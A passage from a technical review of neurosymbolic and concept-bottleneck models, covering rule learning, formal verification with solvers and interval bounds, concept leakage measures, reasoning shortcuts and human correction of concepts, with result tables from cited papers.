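But the next banana may get a different rule. With 12 concepts, each of which can be required, excluded or ignored, there are $3^{12}$ = 531,441 possible rules per class, including the empty one. A proof about all of them could establish almost nothing of interest. Barbiero and colleagues combine the rules from the training examples into one long formula, but they call it an approximation because a new input can produce a rule that isn't in it. An auditor can therefore check each explanation as it appears, but can't approve the rules in advance.

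DCR can still learn good rules. On digit addition it reached 97.4% without being told how to add, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that had the correct rules. Debot and colleagues got weaker results when they ran DCR on their own tasks:

| Task | Network without concepts | CMR | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even coloured digit | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Sum of two digits | 83.3 | 97.5 | 90.7 |
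| Three attributes of a face | 65.7 | 63.6 | 39.3 |
| Restaurant reviews | 88.7 | 85.1 | 67.3 |
| Ten bird species | 64.1 | 60.1 | 50.0 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for the birds, where the score is the area under the ROC curve and guessing gives 50. CMR scores two to four points lower than an unrestricted network on faces, reviews and birds. That loss seems acceptable where the rulebook supports useful proofs, but for the reviews CMR scores 3.5 points lower and the user gets no guarantee about the answer.

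### Rule length

Researchers usually measure a rule's readability by its length, the number of concepts it mentions. One of CMR's rules for faces, "male if not bald and not blurry", has a length of two. CMR's rule for the sooty albatross mentions all 112 bird attributes, 19 of which must be present and 93 absent. A program can check this rule as easily as a short one, but a person would struggle to say what it allows.

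Rule length can also be misleading. CMR's rule for "the first digit is 2 and the second is 1, so the sum is 3" has 20 conditions, because it also excludes the other nine digits for each picture. A reader can skip those 18 conditions, since a picture shows only one digit. The empty rule has length zero but is the least informative, because the selector makes the whole decision. A report on rule length should therefore include how often the selector picks empty or impossible rules.

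The two systems also treat rule length differently in training. CMR's training gives full credit for a condition that matches an example and half credit for ignoring the concept, which favours long, specific rules. DCR chooses which concepts to include in a rule by comparing them with one another. When none stands out, it keeps about half of them, and the user can change a setting to get shorter or longer rules.

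### Using one network to state a property of another

Everything so far starts from the predicted concepts. A property of the whole model has to start from the image, which requires defining, say, a stop sign in terms of pixels. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that anyone who could write down such a definition probably wouldn't need a neural network.

Some systems avoid the problem because their inputs are already measurements. With *Vehicle* (2024), a tool for writing such properties, a designer can specify the safe behaviour of a car controller in metres. For images, Xie, Kersting and Neider propose in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* to train a second network $g$ that detects stop signs. The property of the driving network $f$ then becomes

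$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate} \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

To prove the property, a program writes both networks as one list of equations. Each neuron gets a variable, whose value is the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The program then adds the opposite of the property, namely that $g$ detects a stop sign and $f$ does not decelerate. If a solver shows that no image satisfies all these conditions, the property is proved. If the solver finds an image that does, that image is a counterexample a developer can look at.

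These proofs can take a lot of computation because each neuron can be in either of two states. Two networks with 30 hidden neurons each can together have up to $2^{60}$ combinations of states, about a billion billion. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but they still can't handle large networks.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They kept the problems manageable by shrinking the sign images to 16 by 16 pixels and using at most three small hidden layers. They ran 2,200 tasks with three kinds of property: that a classifier agrees with a specialised detector, that it is confident on typical images, and that two networks give nearly the same output.

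The solver proved the property in 50 tasks, all of which checked whether a traffic-sign classifier and a detector agree. One digit task exceeded the 30-minute limit, and the rest produced counterexamples. Nobody had trained the networks to satisfy the properties, which makes these results less discouraging.

The 50 proofs are surprising because they show two separately trained networks agreeing on every possible input, including random noise. Xie and colleagues suggest that the low resolution of the signs explains this. Another possible explanation is that some detectors almost never respond, since a detector that always returns "no" satisfies the property whatever the classifier does. A proof of this kind should come with the detector's accuracy on labelled images.

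When the solver could use any image as a counterexample, it mostly returned meaningless noise. Xie and colleagues then added an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce typical images and fails on unusual ones, and checked the property only on images the autoencoder could reproduce. The resulting counterexamples looked much more like digits.

### Carrying bounds through the logic

A more modest goal is to check robustness, which means checking whether the model's answer for one image stays the same when every pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for models such as DeepProbLog, in which a compiled circuit computes the probability of an answer.

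Their program replaces each pixel with an interval, from its value minus $\varepsilon$ to its value plus $\varepsilon$. It works out the lowest and highest possible output of each neuron, layer by layer, until it has an interval for each concept. The circuit contains only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the same procedure can continue through the logic to the answer.

Take the road image with probabilities of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, and suppose that the pixel changes can move them within [0.85, 0.95] and [0.1, 0.3]. The circuit for "stop" computes $p_{\text{red}} + (1 - p_{\text{red}})\, p_{\text{ped}}$, so the bounds are

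$$0.85 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.855 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.3 = 0.995.$$

The lower bound is above 0.5, so the model returns "stop" for every image in the range. The bounds are slightly too wide, because the lower one uses 0.85 for the red light in one place and 0.95 in the other. The exact range for these intervals is 0.865 to 0.965. This kind of error can only widen the bounds, so the method may fail to verify a robust image but never verifies one that isn't robust.

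Finding the exact range takes a lot of computation. The formula is linear in each probability when the others are held fixed, so its minimum and maximum occur where every concept's probability is at one end of its interval. Two concepts have four combinations of endpoints and 20 concepts have 1,048,576, and in the worst case a program has to check them all.

In their driving experiment, Manginas and colleagues use two networks. One detects red lights and cars in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The circuit gives the probability of obeying it as

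$$p = p_{\text{brake}} + p_{\text{acc}}\,(1 - p_{\text{red}})(1 - p_{\text{car}}).$$

On an empty road this probability is exactly 1, because the car may either brake or accelerate and the probabilities of the two actions add up to 1. But the interval method doesn't take into account that they add up to 1. If the probability of braking is between 0.3 and 0.9, and that of accelerating is between 0.1 and 0.7, the method adds the two lower bounds and gets 0.4. It therefore fails to verify an image on which the car can't break the rule.

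### How many images the method verifies

For a test with growing amounts of logic, Manginas and colleagues had a model add between two and six handwritten digits. Its image network had two convolutional and two linear layers and read 98% of single digits correctly. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, they compared their method with a hybrid that uses the same intervals for the network but a solver for exact bounds through the logic:

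| Digits in the sum | Interval method | Hybrid with exact logic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The figures are shares of all test sums, including those the model gets wrong. With 98% accuracy per digit, the model should get only about 90% of five-digit sums right, so ordinary errors explain much of the decline.

The interval method loses little precision and saves much time. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and five or six digits, the hybrid verified no sums in 72 hours, even though it could use up to 1,024 threads and the interval method used one. Marabou, the solver that Xie and colleagues built on, averaged 314 seconds per image to check the digit network alone.

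For the driving experiment, the team used 3,143 frames of dashcam video at 240 by 320 pixels and two networks with six layers each. The networks were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per image, with these results:

| Largest change per pixel | As a share of one grey level | Images verified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.3% | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 1.3% | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 2.6% | 82.64% |
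| 0.0005 | 13% | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 26% | 0.00% |

The middle column is based on the usual pixel range of 0 to 1 and a camera that records 256 levels of brightness. On that basis, all the changes are smaller than the smallest difference the camera can record, and the method verifies no images once the changes reach a quarter of that difference. The experiment shows that the calculation is fast enough for realistic images, but the guarantee is far too narrow to cover rain, glare or a dirty lens. Some of the unverified images may well be robust, because the intervals widen with every layer and can become too wide to prove it. Manginas and colleagues expect that tighter bounds would help, as would training that prepares networks for verification.

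### Work in 2026

Scale is still the main obstacle. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports that all existing verifiers can handle only relatively small networks, far smaller than modern foundation models. Its solution is to attach a small module to a large pre-trained network and verify only the module. A "shield" that blocks unsafe actions then needs to run only on inputs the proof doesn't cover. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (August 2026) still lists the limits and scalability of such assurances as a core open challenge.

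Progress on the logic includes *DPNL* (2026), which describes a search that can stop early and still give guaranteed bounds on an answer's probability. If the cases examined so far give 0.7 to "stop" and 0.2 to "go", the remaining 0.1 could belong to either, so the probability of "stop" is between 0.7 and 0.8. These bounds help when the circuit would be too large to compile, but they apply to a single image and don't cover changes to its pixels.

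### What "pedestrian" means in a proof

A proof that uses a network to define "pedestrian" is only as reliable as that network. In the ambulance example, the extractor has swapped pedestrians and red lights, and the logic layer guarantees that the ambulance stops whenever the extractor outputs "pedestrian". Using the same extractor to define "pedestrian" would therefore give a valid proof that the ambulance stops for pedestrians, even though it drives at them.

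A separately trained detector could expose the fault, because the solver would find an image in which the detector identifies a pedestrian but the ambulance still goes. Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid shared mistakes. For example, two networks trained on similar images could both learn to detect the stripes of a crossing instead of pedestrians. Xie and colleagues also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply reference networks.

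Other systems come with no guarantee about perception. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) uses a solver to check reports that a model writes about medical images. The solver tests whether each diagnosis follows from the findings in the same report, using rules that a language model drafted and clinicians corrected. The paper claims only internal consistency, because a diagnosis can pass even if it is based on a shadow that the model described but that isn't in the image.

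Labelled images can supply the missing link between a proof and the world. If a proof shows that the car stops whenever the detector $g$ reports a pedestrian, the car can fail to stop only for pedestrians that $g$ misses:

$$\Pr(\text{no stop} \mid \text{pedestrian}) \;\le\; \Pr(g \text{ misses} \mid \text{pedestrian}).$$

If the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in the labelled images, the car will therefore fail for at most 2% of pedestrians, as long as those images resemble the roads where it will drive. If the concepts are swapped, the detector misses nearly every pedestrian who appears without a red light, and the car could fail for almost 100% of the pedestrians in those scenes. The proof is the same in both cases, and the difference shows up only when the detector is tested on labelled images.

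## Comparison with concept bottlenecks that have no logical constraints

Someone has to write $K$ before anything can be checked or proved against it. An ordinary concept bottleneck model has no $K$ and learns the step from concepts to answer from data. People who read its explanations still need the concepts to mean what their names suggest, the answer to depend only on those concepts, and the last step to be readable. When models with and without $K$ have the same concept labels, supplying the rules seems to do little to give the concepts their intended meaning. The rules help more with the last step, because a reader can check it in advance and it also holds for combinations of concepts that never occurred in training.

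### How information leaks through a concept

Suppose a driving model has a single concept, "red light", but should also stop for pedestrians. Its last layer takes the red-light probability $p$, computes the score $10p - 2$, and stops the car if the score is positive. Training could produce these values:

| In the road | $p$ | Concept, rounded | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.99 | Red light | 7.9 | Stop |
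| Pedestrian only | 0.30 | No red light | 1.0 | Stop |
| Neither | 0.01 | No red light | −1.9 | Go |

Every concept and every decision is correct, but the car stops for the pedestrian only because the extractor has encoded the pedestrian's presence in the size of a number that is supposed to describe traffic lights. This leakage makes corrections dangerous. If a user sees the 0.30, looks at the image and correctly sets the red light to 0, the score changes to −2 and the car drives on.

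Training concepts and answers together encourages this. With the usual logarithmic losses, raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.30 for a pedestrian increases the concept loss by about 0.35 and reduces the answer loss by about 1.73.

The effect can be large in trained models. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes, with eight broad categories as concepts, such as "clothes", "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so even perfect concepts don't distinguish them. The ten classes fall into six of these categories, so a model that always picks one class per category gets 60% right. An ordinary bottleneck got 91.2%, but its accuracy fell to about 60% when the researchers replaced its concepts with the true ones.

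### Three ways to measure it

Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as the accuracy that a model has beyond what the true concepts allow:

$$\Lambda = \max(\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{model}} - \mathrm{ACC}_{\text{true concepts}},\ 0).$$

The ordinary bottleneck on Fashion-MNIST has a leakage of about 31 percentage points. In the driving example, if a quarter of the scenes have only a red light, a quarter have only a pedestrian and the rest have neither, the true concept allows 75% accuracy and the leakage is 25 points. The measure cannot detect leakage when the concepts determine the answer completely, as they do for the bird photographs in the same experiments, because the true concepts then allow 100% accuracy, which no model can exceed.

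A more general measure takes a property $N$ that is not among the concepts, such as the presence of a pedestrian, and asks how much the extractor's outputs $Z$ reveal about it to someone who already knows the true concepts $C$:

$$\mathrm{URR} = \frac{H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C, Z)}{H(N)}.$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the driving example, the uncertainty about pedestrians is 0.81 bits, and it falls to 0.69 bits once we know whether there is a red light. Knowing $p$ removes the remaining 0.69 bits, so the ratio is 0.69/0.81, or 85%. For real models, researchers have to estimate the ratio by training classifiers to predict $N$ with and without $Z$, which requires labels for $N$.

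*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) reports a cruder test. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the images, and trains the model again. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. A bottleneck that passes on only yes-or-no concepts scored 1.0%. A "label-free" bottleneck, which passes continuous concept scores to its last layer, scored 65.3%, about the same as with the correct labels. The test had to switch off a safeguard in the label-free method that normally discards badly learned concepts. Still, the result shows that the last layer can reach its usual accuracy with concept names that mean nothing.

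### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. Training requires each concept to be predictable from its assigned output, but it does not stop the output from containing other information, although the word "bottleneck" suggests that it does. At the extreme, the output for "red light" could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement.

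Their remedy adds a penalty that pulls each output towards a fixed value, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the driving example, scenes with a pedestrian and scenes with an empty road both lack a red light, so they would have to get the same red-light output.

They tested this on pictures of a robot arm holding an object (MPI3D), computer-generated rooms (Shapes3D), everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) and the bird photographs. In each case they left some properties that bear on the answer out of the concepts. The table gives the share of uncertainty about these properties that the outputs remove, followed by answer accuracy, both in percent:

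| Model | Robot arm | Rooms | Photographs | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 / 100.0 | 45.5 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Bottleneck with strong penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

On the birds, the ordinary bottleneck retains as much information beyond its listed concepts as a network with no concepts. The leakage is clearest in the robot arm task, where the model has to name an object's shape from concepts that contain little information about shape. Without leakage it gets about a quarter of the answers right, so leakage accounts for nearly all of the improvement from there to 99.9%. All the bottlenecks predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy on this task, so a test of concept accuracy would not have detected the leakage.

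Bottlenecks also retain information that the task doesn't require. For the rooms, the outputs removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the camera's orientation.

The argument holds up well in the simple scenes, but the remedy is less convincing on ordinary photographs, where the strongest penalty reduced the ratio only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

### Whether fixed rules stop leakage

All these experiments used models that learn their last layer. What happens with given rules depends on what the inference layer receives.

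Abductive learning and Logic Tensor Networks derive their final answer from definite concept values, so the size of a concept's score can't carry extra information. A wrong value still can, as when a network encodes the sum 9 as the digits 0 and 9 when the images show other digits, but checking the concepts against a few labelled images reveals the error.

The semantic loss offers no protection, because its separate answer output can draw on anything in the image.

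DeepProbLog passes on probabilities, which can again carry extra information, although less than in an ordinary bottleneck. With the single rule "stop exactly when there is a red light", a red-light probability of 0.30 gives "stop" a probability of 0.30, and the car goes. Because the rule is fixed, the model can't learn to stop at a threshold of 0.2 instead. With many concepts, however, small probabilities can combine into a large one. If any of 20 hazards requires a stop and each has a probability of 0.05, the probability of "stop" is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 0.64. The reader sees 20 hazards marked absent and a decision to stop. The decision may be sensible caution, or the extractor may be using the probabilities to signal a hazard that is not on the list, such as a fallen tree. Labelled images can distinguish these explanations by showing whether each hazard occurs in 5% of such scenes.

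Rounding the concepts before the last step closes the channel in either kind of model, but the loss of accuracy varies a lot. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, bottlenecks that used probabilities scored 67.5% on the birds and 39.3% on CIFAR-100, while those with definite concepts scored 67.3% and 38.0%. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger drop on the birds, from 75.2% to 63.6%. The model with the smaller losses trains on sampled yes-or-no concepts and averages the resulting answers, so the training method may matter more than the rounding.

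### Learning the concepts and the rule together

When a model learns its last layer without concept labels, errors in the concepts and the rule can cancel out. Suppose the extractor outputs "pedestrian" exactly when there is no pedestrian, and the model learns to stop if there is "a red light or no pedestrian". Every decision is then correct, despite both errors. In this case, renaming the concept to "no pedestrian" corrects both the concept and the rule.

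In a joint reasoning shortcut, no renaming helps. Bortolotti and colleagues introduced the term in their 2025 paper on shortcuts and identifiability. Write $\alpha$ for the mapping from true concepts to predicted ones, $\beta$ for the learned rule and $\beta^*$ for the correct rule. The model fits the training answers perfectly if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g)$$

for every true concept vector $g$ in the data. It has the intended meaning if $\alpha$ only reorders the concepts and renames their values one-to-one, and $\beta$ undoes those changes before applying the correct rule. A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the answers as well as possible without having the intended meaning.

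In one example, a model must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data includes even-even, odd-odd and odd-even pairs, but no even-odd pairs. The model can represent each even digit as 0 and each odd digit as 1, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs, which are 0, 0 and 1. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1 instead of 1.

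A model that has to learn the rule can go wrong in far more ways. For this kind of task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts if the rule is given and about 100,000 if it is not given.

They also prove that if no joint shortcut with definite values exists, every model that reaches the highest possible likelihood has the intended meaning. The proof assumes that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer. It also assumes that spreading probability over two concept vectors with different answers never makes any answer more probable than the better of the two vectors would. This last assumption holds for most of the models they tested, but not for concept bottlenecks in general.

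Their experiments give a fair comparison of given and learned rules, because none of the models had concept labels. They matched the learned concepts to the true ones in the most favourable way before scoring them. For the rule score, they fed the true concepts into the learned rule and compared its answers with the correct ones. All figures are F1 scores:

| Task | Model | Answers | Concepts | Rule |
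|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | DeepProbLog, rule given | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Sum of two digits | Bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sum of two digits | Probabilistic logic, rule learned | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Odd or even sum | DeepProbLog, rule given | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Odd or even sum | Bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Odd or even sum | Probabilistic logic, rule learned | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
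| Scenes of simple objects | DeepProbLog, rule given | 0.99 | 0.25 | – |
| Scenes of simple objects | Bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Scenes of simple objects | Probabilistic logic, rule learned | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Ordinary addition has no shortcuts of either kind when the model reads each digit separately, and the bottleneck learned both the digits and the rule of addition by itself. On the odd-or-even task, providing the rule helped a lot, but most digits were still wrong. However, one bottleneck with a more flexible last layer scored 0.49 on the concepts, slightly above DeepProbLog. In the object scenes, providing the rule made almost no difference to the concepts learned.

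Concept labels don't solve the whole problem. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck on the three kinds of digit pair and tested it on the missing even-odd pairs:

| Supervision besides the answers | Familiar pairs | Even-odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Examples of the rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With full concept labels, the model could read the digits, but its last layer had never learned to handle an even digit followed by an odd one. A rule supplied in advance already covers that case. This is the strongest evidence here for writing $K$ down even when concept labels are plentiful.

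### Side by side on the same tasks

The 2024 benchmark suite rsbench adds networks with no concept layer to the comparison. Bortolotti and colleagues tested a plain network and one built on CLIP, a pre-trained model of images and text. To find concepts inside them, they used a technique called TCAV, which looks for directions in a network's internal values that correspond to a concept. The table gives F1 for answers, then for concepts:

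| Model | Even-odd addition | Kandinsky | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| Plain network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 |
| CLIP | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 |
| Bottleneck, some concept labels | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 |

The bottleneck has the best concepts on every task, but it is the only model that was trained with concept labels: 100 examples covering four of the ten digits, 20 examples for the Kandinsky puzzle, and about 700 for driving. Its lead is therefore not evidence against using logical constraints. The other four models have similar concept scores. The team chose these tasks because they allow shortcuts, and on them the rules gave the neurosymbolic models no clear advantage over a network that was given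 no information about concepts.

A comparison in which both models were trained with concept labels suggests the same. On the real driving scenes, DeepProbLog merely matched the network trained on the labels alone.

The bottleneck does poorly on the Kandinsky puzzle for a different reason. It answers using a weighted sum of concepts, which can't express the puzzle's pattern. The neurosymbolic models were given that pattern as a formula.

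### Learned combinations of concepts

LogicCBMs keep the concept labels of an ordinary bottleneck but put a logic layer between the concepts and the weighted sum. The layer pairs concepts and learns which of 16 logical operations to apply to each pair, using fuzzy versions of the operations so that training can adjust the choice. For example, if "red light" has a value of 0.9 and "pedestrian" has 0.2, "exactly one of the two" has a value of $a + b - 2ab = 0.74$. A linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the results for each class.

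Vemuri and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Birds | Animals | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 75.2 | 88.8 | 55.4 |
| Bottleneck with a multilayer last part | 72.6 | 89.2 | 65.0 |
| LogicCBM | 81.1 | 90.0 | 68.5 |

Corrections also have more effect in a LogicCBM. On the bird images, the team corrected the most misleading pair of concepts in a LogicCBM and, to keep the effort equal, two concepts in an ordinary bottleneck. Among the images that this fixed, the probability of the right species rose by an average of 0.52 in the LogicCBM and 0.21 in the ordinary bottleneck.

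The reader sees short statements instead of single weights. For example, one says that a grasshopper sparrow is either mainly grey or has an olive belly, but not both. On artificial data with known rules, the model recovered the rules exactly. On real photographs, the statements are harder to trust. One is that a beach house has a railing or is a place for reading. Random pairs of concepts worked as well as learned pairs, so another training run could probably produce quite different statements for the same answers. The logic layer receives concept probabilities, so some of the extra accuracy could come from leakage. These rules describe what helped the model predict, and there is no outside $K$ to check them against.

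### Restricting which concepts matter

Kalampalikis and colleagues take the opposite approach with a system called CREAM. A designer draws a graph of which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each class, and the program removes all other connections from the network. In a clothing classifier, for example, the score for "T-shirt" may depend on "tops" but not on "shoes". The designer can also declare concepts mutually exclusive.

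On the incomplete clothing concepts, where a model without leakage can reach at most 60% accuracy, restrictions among the concepts alone left accuracy at 90.3%. Also making the categories mutually exclusive lowered it to 67.6%. Restricting which concepts can affect each class brought it to about 57%, so the measured leakage was zero. Leakage is still possible in principle, because a single value for "tops" could separate shirts from pullovers, with 0.99 for one and 0.90 for the other, but the trained model did not do this.

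On the bird task, with the same labels, CREAM predicted 85.7% of the concepts correctly, compared with 80.9% for the ordinary bottleneck, but its answer accuracy was lower, at 71.1% compared with 73.8%. CREAM also took about 2.4 times as long to train. Users have fewer concepts to correct, since only those with a direct link to a class affect the answer. On the clothing tasks, CREAM reached its best accuracy after at most six or nine corrections.

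A graph specifies less than a formula does. It shows that shoes can't affect the score for "T-shirt", but not what the answer should be when the concept is "tops". A consistency check based on a graph can test only mutual exclusion.

### The case for learning the last layer

The main practical advantage of ordinary bottlenecks is that nobody has to write rules for them. Defining 200 bird species in terms of 112 attributes would take 200 rules, each with exceptions for young birds, females and odd camera angles. A linear layer instead learns workable weights from the photographs.

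Wrong rules can also do more harm than no rules. Suppose someone writes that the car must stop exactly when there is a red light, and forgets pedestrians. The training images still say "stop" for pedestrians, and DeepProbLog can only produce that answer by reporting a red light. Concept labels don't fully prevent this. If an image has the labels "stop" and "no red light", and both losses count equally, training minimises

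$$-\log p - \log(1 - p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. The mistake in the rule has now damaged a concept that had correct labels. A bottleneck with "pedestrian" among its concepts would simply learn to give it weight.

Tolerance of missing concepts is a weaker argument, because it is often due to leakage. When a bottleneck reaches 91% accuracy with concepts that support only 60%, its explanations don't show where the extra accuracy comes from. CREAM can handle missing concepts openly, with a side channel that carries information from the image directly to the answer. CREAM switches this channel off at random during training so that the model continues to rely on its concepts. The side channel raised accuracy on the clothing task with missing concepts from 57.1% to 92.4%.

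Kalampalikis and colleagues then measure how much of the prediction comes from the concepts:

$$\mathrm{CCI} = \frac{\phi_c}{\phi_c + \phi_y},$$

where $\phi_c$ and $\phi_y$ are the contributions of the concepts and the side channel to the model's predictive power. They recommend keeping this share above one half. On the birds, a model that switched the channel off 80% of the time stayed above that level with only about a tenth of the concepts left. At 10%, it fell below once about 40% of the concepts were missing. A reader still can't see what passes through the side channel, but can at least see how much the answer depends on it.

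## What people can find and correct by inspecting the concepts

All of these designs depend on somebody reading the concepts and noticing when one is wrong. If $K$ is explicit, a program can check the step from concepts to answer. A person still has to compare the concepts with the image, and experiments suggest that people often miss errors at this step.

### Following one wrong decision

Suppose a car with the small driving rule fails to stop at a crossing. The car's log records a probability of 0.03 for a red light and 0.10 for a pedestrian, so "go" has a probability of 0.97 × 0.90, or about 0.87. An auditor can check this arithmetic, then open the image and see a pedestrian half hidden behind a van. Setting the pedestrian's probability to 1 changes the answer to "stop", so the fault is in how the extractor recognises pedestrians, and the rule doesn't need to change.

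Other wrong decisions lead to different diagnoses:

| Concepts match the image | Answer follows from $K$ | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The extractor misread the image |
| Yes | No | The model broke the rule, as one trained with the semantic loss can |
| Yes | Yes | $K$ is incomplete, for example because it leaves out fallen trees |

With an ordinary concept bottleneck, which has no $K$, the auditor can't distinguish the last two cases.

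The procedure starts from a wrong decision, so it misses errors that haven't yet caused one. If the extractor overlooks a pedestrian at a red light, the car still stops, so nobody has a reason to inspect the image. The same error would be dangerous at a green light. A model that has swapped pedestrians and red lights makes no wrong decisions under this rule, so the auditor has to look at correct decisions too. If 5% of images show a pedestrian and no red light, a random sample of 59 images has a 95% chance of including at least one such image. Picking one deliberately is quicker, but only an auditor who already suspects the swap would think to do so.

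Correcting one concept can also make the answer wrong. On an image with only a pedestrian, the swapped model predicts a red light and no pedestrian, and correctly answers "stop". If the auditor removes the false red light, the answer changes to "go", and it returns to "stop" only when the auditor also adds the pedestrian. An auditor who judged each correction by its effect on the answer would undo the first one, although it was right.

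Even a complete correction fixes only that one decision. The extractor will make the same mistake on the next image unless someone changes the model.

### The grey cube in CLEVR-Hans

Machine learning researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for models that get the right answer for the wrong reason, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from its questioners. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) introduces a dataset for testing whether explanations in terms of objects and their properties can reveal and correct this behaviour.

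The first example uses handwritten digits, with each digit given its own colour during training. An ordinary image network classified 100% of the training pictures correctly but only 23% of the test pictures, where the colours no longer matched the digits. When it misread a zero as a nine, a heat map of the important pixels correctly highlighted the zero but did not show that the network was responding to the colour.

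Their dataset, CLEVR-Hans, does the same with computer-generated scenes of several objects. Its smaller version has three classes, each with 3,000 training images. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in training but has a random colour in the test. Scenes in the second class contain a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere is always metal in training but can be rubber in the test. The third class has no misleading pattern. The larger version has seven classes, four of them with misleading patterns.

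The model has two parts. The first, which the team had already trained with concept labels, finds the objects and predicts their properties. The second is a learned network that classifies the scene from those properties. Stammer and colleagues call the model neurosymbolic, but it is closer to a concept bottleneck than to DeepProbLog because it has no fixed $K$.

To explain a prediction, they estimate how much each property contributed. With $z_j$ as the value of property $j$ and $g$ as the score for the class, the contribution is

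$$e_j = z_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g(\alpha z)}{\partial z_j}\, d\alpha.$$

The calculation raises all the properties together from zero to their actual values and, for each one, adds up how strongly the score responds to it along the way. Suppose a model computes its score for the first class by multiplying "large cube" by "grey", and both are 1. Each property then gets a contribution of 0.5, so the user can see that colour affects the score when it shouldn't.

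The user responds by marking which properties ought to matter, with $A_j = 1$ for those and 0 for the rest. Further training adds a penalty for explanations that differ from the marks:

$$\lambda\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j} (A_{ij} - e_{ij})^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the marks are 1 for "large cube" and 0 for "grey", so the penalty is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 before weighting. A model that relies only on the cube has no penalty.

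The table shows accuracy in percent on images with the misleading patterns and on test images without them:

| Model | Three classes: with | Three classes: without | Seven classes: with | Seven classes: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Image network, corrected heat maps | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Object-based model | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Object-based model, corrected explanations | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

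The object-based model also lost 17 points on the three-class test, so readable concepts did not prevent the error, but they made it possible to describe and penalise it. Correcting the heat maps made the image network focus on the right objects but barely helped with three classes, because the grey colour and the cube occupy the same pixels. It helped more with seven classes.

The team simulated a user who knew the complete rule for every class; no people took part. Someone with that knowledge could have written the rules down as $K$ instead of training the second part. A more realistic user might know only that colour is irrelevant to the first class. Stammer and colleagues tested something close to this with a single instruction never to use "grey". Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are equally large,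 average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. The instruction fixed the error that the user knew about but apparently caused others, so an auditor should retest every class after a correction.

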